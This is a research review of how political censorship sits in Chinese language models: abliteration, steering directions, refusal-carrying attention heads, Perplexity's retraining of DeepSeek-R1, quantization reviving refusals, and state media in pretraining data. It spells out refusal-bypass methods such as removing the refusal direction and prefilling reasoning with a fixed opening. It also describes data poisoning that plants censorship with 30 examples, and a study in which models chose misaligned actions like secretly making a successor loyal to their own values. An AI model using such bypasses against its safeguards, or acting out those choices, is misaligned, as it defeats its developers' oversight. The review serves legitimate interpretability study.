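In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) tested whether such an edit also removes a model's political stance. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with an abliterated version. Each model answered yes or no to pairs of opposing statements in Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan), Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and English. For each pair, Ko subtracted the probability of agreeing with Beijing's position from the probability of agreeing with the opposing statement. A score of +1 means the model consistently rejects Beijing's position, and −1 means it consistently accepts it.

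| Measure | Language | Original | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on 1989 | All three | 23 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Score on 1989 | Traditional | +0.09 | +0.52 |
| | Simplified | −0.01 | +0.42 |
| | English | +0.06 | +0.67 |
| Score on Taiwan's status | Traditional | −0.07 | +0.20 |
| | Simplified | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| | English | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic | Traditional | 0.92 | 0.77 |
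| | Simplified | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| | English | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The results for 1989 are good evidence that the model retained some facts. The original model barely distinguished the statement that the army fired on civilians from its denial. After the edit, that pair scored between +0.63 and +0.85. The edit added no text about 1989, so the model must already have had a basis for telling the statements apart.

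The edited model kept much of the official stance. In Simplified Chinese, it accepted with a probability of 0.60 that the 1989 movement was a "counter-revolutionary riot", but also with a probability of 0.67 that it was peaceful and pro-democratic. In open answers, it used Beijing's names for the events without attributing them to the government. The phrase "an inalienable part of China" or a close variant appeared in 166 of the original model's 243 open answers and 115 of the edited model's.

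Ko also asked who actually governs Taiwan, which is a matter of fact, whereas an answer about the island's disputed status might show only the model's stance. The edited model agreed that Taiwan was under the jurisdiction of the People's Republic with a probability of 0.89 in Simplified Chinese and 0.70 in English. When Ko called the island "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the probabilities fell to 0.05 and 0.32. The model seems to know who governs Taiwan, though the longer name also hints at the answer. Removing the refusal direction alone did not bring that knowledge out.

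Ko's second pair of models shows why researchers need to test opposing statements. After abliteration, the Nemotron 3.5 Bolt model from the American company NVIDIA became more likely to agree that Taiwan is a country (from 0.22 to 0.51 in Traditional Chinese), but also that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic (from 0.42 to 0.60). The edit had mostly made the model more likely to agree in general. Researchers who tested only the first statement could have mistaken this for the recovery of a hidden view.

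Some of the edited Qwen model's improvement could come from lighter compression rather than from the edit itself. Both Qwen models were heavily compressed, but 89 of the 144 parts that differed were stored more precisely in the edited version. Someone else had made the edit, and Ko could confirm which parts had changed but not how they had computed the new values.

The surviving stance is what we would expect if post-training had strengthened Beijing's position. But that position could also be the most common one in the text a model learned from. Ko found that web pages in Simplified Chinese used official terms about Taiwan 3.7 times as often as pages in Traditional Chinese. The unedited NVIDIA model had a 0.91 probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic when the prompt was in Simplified characters, and 0.06 when the same prompt was in Traditional ones. Without results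 from Qwen's base model, we can't tell how much of Qwen's stance came from post-training.

Stance was also harder to change through activations than refusal was. Adding a direction computed from statements about the Republic of China raised scores on new statements by only 0.04 to 0.06, while subtracting it lowered them by more. A four-sentence system prompt describing Taiwan as a sovereign state raised the abliterated Qwen's scores on Taiwan to between +0.93 and +0.97. Because the prompt supplied the answers, these scores show how readily the model follows its context, not what it would otherwise believe. They also show that the model does not repeat its stance regardless of context.

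### The components that carry the signal

A direction describes a pattern in the activations but doesn't identify the parts of the model that produce it. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for those parts among the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B, which are small components that move information from one token to another. The study used 120 pairs of questions, such as one about Tiananmen Square paired with one about the Berlin Wall.

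Frank proposes that one head in the middle of the model acts as a "gate" that starts the signal to refuse, and that later heads act as "amplifiers" that strengthen it. The gate contributes less than 1% of the final push towards refusal, so a search for the largest contributors would miss it. To find it, Frank took ten candidate heads and swapped each one's activations between the harmless and sensitive questions in a pair, testing whether this made the model treat each question more like the other.

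The swap had real but small effects, closing 1.13% of the measured gap between the two questions for the sensitive question and opening 0.34% of it for the harmless one. None of 10,000 random reassignments of the signs produced as large a combined effect. Disabling the gate also weakened the push towards refusal from five of six later heads, but strengthened it from the sixth. In a smaller check with 20 pairs, disabling the gate reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for randomly chosen heads at similar depths.

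Frank's gap measures how much less probability the model gives to the harmless question's answer when the sensitive question comes before it, so it reflects more than a tendency to refuse. An answer about the Berlin Wall would be unlikely after a question about Tiananmen even without political training. A head that only carried the name of the place could therefore look like part of a gate, and this head does attend mainly to the sensitive word. The effect on later heads is better evidence, because there Frank measured the push towards words that begin a refusal.

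There were also few refusals that needed explaining. The unaltered model refused all eight questions about Tiananmen but only one of the other 112, which was about Falun Gong. Automatic judges classified all its answers about Hong Kong and the Cultural Revolution as factual. People who checked a sample found that the judges had missed some refusals, but not enough to change the overall pattern. The gate may therefore be part of a mechanism specific to Tiananmen, while official framing on other subjects comes from elsewhere in the model.

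The mechanism also involves more than one component. Layers that process each token separately, outside the attention heads, supplied about 23% of the push towards refusal across the 120 pairs and about 61% on questions about a single topic. The clearest test of behaviour used harmful requests to Phi-4-mini, which refused all 33 in the sample that people scored. It still refused 32 with its gate disabled, but only eight after an intervention on ten heads across several layers. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, an intervention on several groups of heads removed only one refusal out of 30, even though disabling the gate had changed the later heads.

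Frank also changed the political signal in Qwen3-8B by adding or subtracting a fixed amount of the direction, instead of a multiple of each activation's reading. Subtracting enough of it reduced refusals on Tiananmen from eight out of eight to none. Automatic judges labelled some of the new answers factual, whereas hardly any were in the earlier experiment. The fixed subtraction may have preserved more of the facts. But Frank treats these labels as exploratory, and an automatic judge could mistake a fluent answer for a factual one.

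### Several directions and repeated decisions

A single direction may be too simple to describe newer models. The blogger s314 found three directions involved in Qwen3.5-9B's political answers. Early layers determined how the model would respond, and later layers repeated the decision. If so, an intervention on one late layer may fail because the other layers still carry the same decision. This fits Frank's finding that disabling one head did little, while changing heads across several layers did much more. Such redundancy would also make a failed intervention poor evidence that the model has lost the facts.

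Cyberey and Evans report a similar complication in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where a direction separate from the refusal direction suppresses the model's reasoning. Shifting activations in the opposite direction restored the reasoning and removed censorship. Removing only the refusal direction from such a model could leave a second restriction in place.

When s314 corrected Qwen3.5-9B's signals too strongly, the model produced denials instead of the truth. A possible explanation is that the correction moves the model's activation towards those for harmless questions, which isn't the same as moving it towards the truth. A small correction may make the model less likely to censor its answer. But if the correction is too large, the activation may represent something like "nothing sensitive happened here", which would lead the model to deny the event.

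A researcher who tested only a strong intervention would see false answers and might conclude that post-training had overridden the facts, even if a weaker intervention would have restored them. Testing several strengths helps, provided that the researcher checks the answers against known facts and doesn't just count refusals.

In s314's experiments, official Chinese phrases also turned up in answers about Kosovo, which declared independence from Serbia in 2008. The subject is related, since Beijing doesn't recognise Kosovo as a state, but the phrases evidently weren't tied to Taiwan or Tibet. Frank found something similar by adding Qwen3-8B's political direction to harmless matched questions. The model refused up to six of eight questions in some groups. It never refused those matched with Hong Kong and Falun Gong, but the judges recorded official framing in its answers.

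These results suggest that post-training changed, among other things, a general way of responding that the model can apply to new subjects, as strengthening predicts. They don't show that the model normally applies it to those subjects, because the signal was added artificially. The evidence that official language spreads without intervention comes from CEIAS's unaltered models.

### Can researchers separate the facts from the restriction?

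Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, makes another case for entanglement. Adding a single direction to Qwen3-4B's base model corrected none of five facts on security-related subjects in any of 30 settings, while a small trained add-on corrected all five. Sanchez then trained such add-ons for three sizes of Qwen3 on 15 facts about Chinese politics. They corrected all 15 every time, but only 11% to 39% of 16 facts left out of the training.

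Each fact was presented as a true statement and several false alternatives in official language, and the model passed if it gave the true statement the highest probability. An add-on with 786,432 parameters could learn 15 of these facts by simply memorising the preferred sentences, so the 16 unseen facts are the better test of whether it had removed a general restriction. If one shallow restriction covered all the facts in the same way, learning to remove it from 15 of them should have helped with most of the others.

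But the low success rate is hard to interpret, because Sanchez gives two very different starting points. The unaltered 8-billion-parameter model passed 14 of the 31 facts (45%) in a normal run, but the test of the add-ons put it at 6.5% before training, apparently because that test calculated scores differently. The add-ons for this model reached 11% and 22.5% on unseen facts, which is better than 6.5% but well below 45%.

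A more basic problem is that these were base models. Sanchez describes the failures as suppression by later training, which a base model hasn't had. The 8-billion-parameter model passed eight of the nine facts with neutral wording but only one of the five with the most provocative wording. That gap could reflect official text in its pretraining data, or the model may have assigned higher probability to more natural-sounding sentences, whether or not they were true. If there was no mask to remove, the failure to remove one is not evidence about whether post-training entangled a mask with the facts.

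The evidence for masking is stronger on facts than on stance. Ko's edit restored the distinction between the shootings and their denial without supplying any facts, although the difference in compression leaves some doubt. The evidence for entanglement comes mostly from directions that may have mixed the topic with the restriction, or from base models that may never have had a restriction. The topic and the restriction may still overlap in some models, in which case a small change could not cleanly restore every fact the model had retained.

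Researchers could test this properly by keeping the question constant and varying whether the model censors its answer. Qwen3-32B censored less after unrelated conversation in the elicitation experiments, so they could record its activations for the same Tiananmen question with and without such a conversation. They could then take the difference between the two recordings and subtract the corresponding difference for harmless questions, which would remove the general effect of a longer context. Because both recordings use the Tiananmen question, the resulting direction should contain much less information about the place or the year. If removing that direction still made the model describe Pearl Harbor, the case for entanglement would be much stronger.

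## Retraining, compressing and copying the models

Removing one direction is a small, targeted change to a model. Companies outside China make broader changes for commercial reasons. They train Chinese models further, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and train new models on their answers. Whether the resulting models still give the official answers is evidence about how firmly political training is fixed in the weights.

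### Perplexity's attempt to remove the censorship

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer political questions. According to the company's description, quoted in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity then built a multilingual classifier for these topics and used it to collect 40,000 prompts from users who had agreed to let the company train on their queries.

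The model's release page, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely a model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* gives the results for a smaller version with 70 billion parameters. The "China Censorship" score fell from 80.53 to 0.2, while scores on public tests of mathematics and general knowledge moved by less than half a point.

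So the default answer was easy to change. But this doesn't show that R1 had retained the facts, because Perplexity trained it on the censored topics. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company gathered factual responses as well as questions, so the new training could have supplied any facts R1 lacked. The honesty training in the elicitation experiments avoided this problem by leaving those topics out.

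A comparison in *R1dacted* suggests that R1 didn't need to learn the facts from Perplexity. The researchers started the original R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", and repeated them if the model still skipped its reasoning. This produced full answers to 97.86% of the 10,030 prompts that R1 normally censors. They then compared the original R1's answers to 600 of these prompts with R1 1776's. OpenAI's o3 judged the original R1 more accurate in 62.5% of the pairs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58%.

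These are preferences between two answers, so they don't measure either model's accuracy. Still, if R1 had lost the facts and Perplexity had restored them, we would expect R1 1776 to win. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false, and judged the original R1 correct in dating his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s. R1 1776 may have learned to write about dissidents as the government's critics do, and added the most famous events whether or not they applied to Qin. One example can't establish that, but it shows that a model can drop the government's position and still get the facts wrong.

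### The compressed version refused again

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched for refused topics without choosing candidates in advance. They started a model's reasoning with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and let it continue the list. For each new item, they had the model write six requests for help and respond to them. An item counted as refused if the model declined at least half the time. They then used the refused items as starting points for further lists.

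They ran this search on two versions of the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776, one with 16-bit weights, as in Perplexity's public release, and one compressed to 8 bits. The 8-bit model refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, and the 16-bit model refused none. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit model skipped its reasoning and apologised, while the 16-bit model described the protests.

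Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals through Perplexity's public API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API had been running the compressed version, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

The same fault may explain an earlier test result. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (March 2025) reported that Perplexity's free version of R1 1776 still answered in Chinese that Taiwan had been "an inalienable part of China since ancient times". The model also praised the government's record in Xinjiang. Its English answers were more nuanced, so the retraining may instead have worked less well in Chinese. But the 16-bit model that Rager and colleagues tested answered in both languages.

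### How rounding can undo training

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give a standard formula for a group of weights w stored with N bits each:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Here Δ is the gap between neighbouring permitted values. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With 4 bits the gap is 0.8/8 = 0.1, and with 8 bits it is 0.8/128 = 0.00625. Now suppose retraining moves one weight in the group from 0.32 to 0.34.

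| Precision | Before retraining | After retraining | Change that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 8 bits | 0.31875 | 0.3375 | 0.01875 |
| 4 bits | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Rounding to 4 bits erases the change, because both values become 0.3, but rounding to 8 bits preserves nearly all of it. A much smaller change, from 0.32 to 0.321, would disappear even with 8 bits.

Not every small change disappears, though. A weight that starts close to a rounding boundary will cross it and move by a whole gap. If the gap is 0.00625 and the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 0.001 makes 16% of them cross. Each of those moves by 0.00625, so the average change is still 0.001. Rounding therefore replaces many small adjustments with a few large ones, and the training loses its effect if the large ones together no longer do what the small ones did.

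Zhang and colleagues found that compressing a model can restore knowledge it was trained to forget. In one experiment, training a model to forget the Harry Potter novels lowered its score for reproducing the text word for word from 99.8 to 13.0. Compressing the model to 4 bits raised the score to 75.6. Across the forgetting methods that also tried to protect the model's other abilities, compression raised the average share of "forgotten" knowledge that the model retained from 21% to 83%.

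Compressing to 8 bits had almost no effect in these experiments (the Harry Potter score was 12.4), which makes the R1 1776 result harder to explain. Methods for forgetting typically use very low learning rates and so change the weights very little, yet 8-bit rounding did not undo those changes. If rounding alone undid Perplexity's retraining, that retraining must have made even smaller changes, or ones that were easier to disrupt.

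### Other explanations for the refusals

Rounding could instead have reversed a close choice between reasoning and skipping it. In DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter model, Rager and colleagues found that the model skipped its reasoning in 96% of refusals. Skipping alone wasn't enough to cause a refusal, since forcing the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions produced only three. But on sensitive questions, whether the model starts to reason may determine the whole answer, as the trick with R1's opening words suggests. A small rounding error at that point could bring back the old behaviour even if most of Perplexity's changes were intact.

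The difference might also come from the chat template rather than from rounding, if the compressed version used a different template that made it easier to skip the reasoning. The scoring may also exaggerate the difference, because a model counts as refusing if it declines three of six requests but not if it declines two.

There has been little replication. *R1dacted* reports that R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 prompts when the researchers sent them to Perplexity's service. But the prompts were in English, and the queries may have come after the fix, since the paper appeared in May 2025. There seems to be no independent comparison of the two versions under matched conditions, although both the retrained model and the DeepSeek model it started from are public. Researchers could compress both models in the same way and count how many of the weights that retraining changed still differ,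 as *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) does for models trained to forget. If hardly any differ, rounding is probably responsible. If most do, the cause is more likely a tipped decision or the template.

The compressed model refused with the same stock apology that *R1dacted* records for the original R1. Rounding noise or a different template would not have produced that wording on its own. Whichever of these explanations is right, DeepSeek's refusal was presumably still in the weights after retraining had lowered the censorship score to 0.2.

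### One layer over another

Perplexity's correction may therefore have been a thin layer over DeepSeek's training, as DeepSeek's training would be over pretraining if the masking account is right. Perplexity found the censorship gone when it tested the model's default answers, but the same kind of test on R1 would suggest that the censored facts were gone.

DeepSeek's refusal training and Perplexity's correction of it may differ in depth. The 70-billion-parameter model began as Meta's Llama, which DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. According to *R1dacted*, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, 20 times the number of prompts Perplexity collected. If rounding caused the refusals to return, the compression disabled Perplexity's correction but left DeepSeek's refusals in place. A return to behavior learned from the larger body of earlier training would also fit the idea of elasticity.

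There is little sign that compression restores the answers a model gave before its political training, though it could if the training only masked those answers. The heavily compressed Qwen model in Ko's study still refused most questions about 1989.

But whether the effects of training survive compression depends on how large the weight changes are and where they fall, so survival doesn't mean that training has overridden what came before. Zhang and colleagues made forgetting more robust by using a higher learning rate on selected parts of the model, and 4-bit compression then no longer restored the Harry Potter text. *KUDA* (2026) describes another method whose effects survive both 8-bit and 4-bit compression. A developer could presumably strengthen a political restriction in the same way without removing any more of the knowledge behind it.

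### Retraining for the Japanese market

Perplexity's training was about Chinese censorship, but most companies retrain models for other purposes. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, examined four models that Japanese companies had made from Alibaba's Qwen with further pretraining on Japanese text. They asked the models 300 questions in Chinese about overthrowing the state, harming its image and dividing the country. The questions came from a test set by Fudan University and a Chinese standards institute. They searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" (a refusal) and "As an AI language model" (a reservation).

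On average, 17 Chinese models refused or expressed a reservation in 40.7% of their answers, the four Japanese models in 11.7%, and four versions of Llama in 5.8%. Among the Japanese models, the rate was 0% for two, 11% for one and 35.7% for one. The two that still refused also gave answers that repeated the Chinese government's positions. One stated that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China, and another called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive".

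A phrase search misses official framing, but Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers and found that the political character had weakened considerably in the two models that scored 0%. Many of the questions would draw refusals or hedging from any cautious model. For example, one asks how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence. One of the Llama models refused or hedged on 21.3% of the set.

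General training on Japanese text wears away official answers in some models but leaves them largely in place in others. Why the four models differed is unclear. The study doesn't name them, and its list of Japanese models often identifies the starting point only by a name such as "Qwen-14B", which could mean a base model or a chat model. If the two that kept official positions started from base models, those positions came from Qwen's pretraining text, and the result is not evidence about how well post-training lasts.

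### What a copy can reveal

Further training starts from a model's existing weights, so the resulting model can show whether old knowledge or restrictions have survived. Distillation trains a different model using only the original's outputs. If a copy of R1 built on Llama describes the Tiananmen crackdown accurately, it may have learned the facts from Meta's pretraining text, so its answer is not evidence that R1 retained them. If the copy refuses, it probably learned to do so from R1's outputs, but the refusal doesn't show whether R1's own refusal replaced anything in R1. Distilled copies can therefore be used to test how restrictions spread, but they are poor evidence of overriding or masking in the original.

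Researchers don't even agree on how much censorship DeepSeek's Llama copy has:

| Source | What it counted | Result for the 70-billion-parameter Llama copy |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Evasive or sanitised answers | Score of 80.53 |
| Rager and colleagues | Topics with at least half of requests refused | Refused a wide range of topics sensitive in China |
| *R1dacted* | Refusals and template-like replies to 10,030 prompts | 0.15% |
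| *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* | Falsehoods | Significantly fewer than R1 |

The last of these suggests that the copy may tell fewer falsehoods because Llama itself wasn't censored. That can't fully explain the low censorship rate in *R1dacted*, where DeepSeek's copies built on Alibaba's Qwen models censored almost as little (0.26% to 0.30%).

Much of the disagreement could come from how each team started the model's turn. In the *R1dacted* tests, the few censored answers from the 70-billion-parameter copy all came after some reasoning, whereas Rager and colleagues found that its refusals nearly always came without any. If the software used for *R1dacted* started the model's reasoning for it, that would have had much the same effect as the paper's own trick for getting R1 to answer.

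Copying can transfer censorship when the training examples contain it. *R1dacted* added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a small Qwen chat model on the mixture. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With only ten censored answers, the rate was 82%, or 98.5% when all ten used the same refusal. Scores on mathematics and science barely fell, but the censorship spread to other Chinese political topics, and the model began to skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

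Thirty examples are unlikely to have erased what the model knew about Taiwan, so it seems that very little training can change what a model says without removing what it knows. Using Qwen probably helped, because Frank's study had found frequent propaganda in the Chinese answers of a Qwen model of the same generation and size. The examples may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency. Repeating the experiment with Llama would show how much of the effect depends on that tendency.

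The American company CTGT tested the opposite case in July 2026, using training examples unrelated to politics. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, posted by its founder as cgorlla, describes using DeepSeek V4 Flash to train OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models on finance tasks. The company then compared answers to 152 pairs of questions, such as one about the Great Leap Forward and one about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, in close agreement with 96 human ratings. DeepSeek's answers to the core political pairs differed by 45 points. For every model trained on its outputs, the gap stayed within one point of that of the original GPT-OSS model.

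This is a useful check, but a weak test of whether copying spreads censorship. The examples contained no material that is sensitive in China, and there were only 220 training prompts, according to a passage from the company's write-up quoted by a reader. Censorship could have reached the students only through "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs on unrelated subjects. cgorlla expected no transfer because earlier experiments had found this mainly between models that start from the same weights, and DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models start from different ones.

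Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, notes that CTGT tested only one pairing and didn't establish why the censorship failed to carry over. The headline overstates the result, because GPT-OSS never had DeepSeek's restrictions and so the experiment didn't undo them. CTGT also has a commercial interest, since it sells distilled models to financial firms, some of which hesitate to use anything derived from a Chinese model. However, the distilled models it sells don't use Chinese models.

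CTGT plans to repeat the test with a Chinese student model such as Qwen. That would show whether training on unrelated DeepSeek outputs can strengthen official answers that a model already tends to give. A stricter test of subliminal learning would need a student that starts from the same weights as its DeepSeek teacher.

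## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Retraining and compression start from a finished model, so they can't vary what it learned in pretraining. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share their pretraining and differ in their later training. The natural experiment lacks the opposite pair, two models with the same political post-training but only one pretrained on critical accounts of Chinese politics. If post-training overrides what a model learned in pretraining, the two would end up much alike. If it only masks that knowledge, elicitation would recover the facts only from the model pretrained on those accounts.

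Nobody seems to have published such a pair. The closest studies add state media to a model's training text, change how that text portrays AI, or filter out a technical subject.

### State media in a public corpus

The most relevant work is *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six studies that Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. They started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and nearly 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then looked for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus built from web crawls. Two documents matched if they shared enough five-word sequences. Human readers judged that at least 85% of even the weakest matches involved copying.

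More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded official websites would still collect most of the matching text.

Waight and colleagues point out that this is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. But they counted Wikipedia documents by web address and state media documents by copied text. When they matched Wikipedia by text too, the ratio fell to 12.

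To test whether commercial models had been trained on such text, the researchers gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages no more often, although the state-media phrases were generally harder to predict.

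### Adding scripted news to Llama

The third study tests cause and effect. Waight and colleagues took Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, which had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese text:

- news articles that followed a government script
- other articles from state-controlled media, of similar topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX

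The researchers gave every version the same brief post-training on 6,706 mostly English instructions, then asked each one 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer of a Llama given only the post-training. The score is the share of answers judged more favourable, so 50% would mean no change.

After 6,400 examples of scripted news, each at most 512 tokens long (no more than 3.3 million tokens in total), the score for questions in Chinese was nearly 80%. The other two sets of text raised the score by less, so Chinese text in general accounts for some of the effect and scripted news adds to it. After 64,000 examples, the version trained on scripted news denied that China was an autocracy and called it a democratic country. The original model and the version trained on web pages called it autocratic.

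The score measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. But the pattern was the same when GPT-4o rated each answer on its own, and in a repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.1.

Because the experiment varied only the training text, it could show that the text caused the change. The size of the effect is less certain to carry over to ordinary pretraining. Llama was trained on the scripted news last, and models tend to retain more from late in training. Its training data also included little other Chinese text.

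The stance was still visible after post-training in English, but translating the same instructions into Chinese made the effect smaller. General post-training in a language may therefore weaken a political stance the model learned in that language, even if the training isn't aimed at politics. Commercial developers use far more post-training data than this experiment did, in several languages, so they could weaken such a stance further without meaning to.

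### Commercial models and other countries

If commercial models absorbed state media in the same way, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell the original language. Nine research assistants judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable 75.3% of the time on average, compared with 52.8% for questions about other countries.

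With an AI judge, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. It was higher for GPT-4o (84.0%) than for GPT-3.5 (72.6%), so greater capability did not remove the difference. The difference persisted with questions real users asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

The final study covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. When a country's press was less free, the models tended to describe its government more favourably in its own language than in English. For countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or a slight one in the other direction. The pattern was similar when Spanish or Chinese replaced English, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

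Only some of this evidence is causal:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text and completing phrases | Nothing in the models' training | State media is in a public corpus and probably in commercial training data |
| Further pretraining of Llama | The added text | State media can shift a model's stance |
| Chinese and English questions | The language of the question | Language changes the answer, for whatever reason |
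| 37 countries | The language of the question, but not press freedom | The shift in favour of a government goes with low press freedom |

The gap between Chinese and English could also come from Chinese writers who admire their country without being told to by the state. Across the 37 countries, press freedom is correlated with wealth, the amount of text online and many other factors. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six studies together. That seems a reasonable explanation for the direction of the effect, but nobody has measured how much of the gap in GPT-4o or Claude comes from state media.

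### A stance that no developer asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic had no evident reason to train their models to favour the Communist Party when answering in Chinese. If that stance came from pretraining text, ordinary post-training didn't remove it, which suggests that post-training has limited effect on subjects it doesn't address. This isn't evidence about what happens to a stance that a developer deliberately trains against.

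Ko's edited Qwen model kept repeating Beijing's position on Taiwan. The Llama result also makes it more plausible that the model learned this position from Chinese web text rather than from political post-training.

Chinese training text alone doesn't easily explain why DeepSeek's R1 favours China. Waight and colleagues compared R1 with GPT-4o, which also served as the judge. R1's answers were more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts, in English as well as Chinese. In the Llama experiment, by contrast, scripted news had a weaker effect in English than in Chinese, and among other languages it most affected those that share characters with Chinese. Pan and Xu's finding that language mattered less than the developer's country is also hard to explain by Chinese text alone. Post-training that works across languages is a likely reason, although R1 may also have been trained on enough Chinese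 text for its stance to carry over into English.

Training text may also shape the political stances of models made outside China. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared three open models with samples of their training text. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, the stances in the text correlated with the models' stances at 0.88. The correlation was already present in most of the base models and persisted through post-training.

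That result could mean that the stance from pretraining survived post-training, or that post-training taught it again. The two kinds of data leaned the same way in OLMo 3, the only model whose post-training data was available. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in its main pretraining corpus and by 6.3 to 1 in the first stage of post-training. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need post-training that is neutral or pushes the other way.

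### Different stories about AI, the same post-training

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, kept post-training constant and varied the pretraining data about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text, another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One set of synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other showed them behaving badly.

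All the versions then went through the same post-training. They were trained twice on 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens), then on roughly 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This is less than 1% of the number of tokens used in pretraining, but it is substantial for a research model.

The researchers tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users wanted. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action when the prompt described the model as an AI.

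| What the model read about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Little, because of filtering | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Added stories of good behaviour | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Added stories of bad behaviour | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Added stories of bad behaviour, only at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |

Before post-training, the stories of good behaviour lowered the rate by 35.5 points compared with ordinary text. Afterwards the gap was 28.6 points, about 80% of its original size. With other system prompts, as little as 61% of the gap remained. Filtering had a smaller benefit before post-training, and less of it remained afterwards, between 30% and 70%.

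The effect also extended to 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no stories, so it did not come only from memorised answers. These questions did deal with similar risks, however.

Post-training changed the effect of the stories of bad behaviour much more. Adding them at the end of pretraining raised the rate by 28.8 points, but only 6.5 points of that increase remained after post-training. The model trained on them throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train away from bad behaviour if it has learned clearly what bad behaviour is. If that applied to politics, a model that had learned the critics' case well could be easier to censor. But they trained each version only once, and the reversal didn't happen when the stories were added only at the end of pretraining.

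In this experiment, what the models learned in pretraining lasted better when it agreed with post-training. For a state-aligned model, official articles would agree with post-training and foreign reports would conflict with it, so the official stance might last well while the critical one faded from the default answers. That is close to what strengthening predicts. But the researchers didn't try to elicit the bad behaviour that post-training had suppressed, so it may still have been available in other contexts.

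The comparison has a more serious limit. Post-training hardly changed the model pretrained on ordinary text, whose rate fell from 44.7% to 41.0%. According to Tice and colleagues, the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous user requests, whereas the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking. The result therefore shows mainly that a disposition can survive post-training on other subjects. Chinese developers, by contrast, train on the subjects they want to control, probably until the default answer changes.

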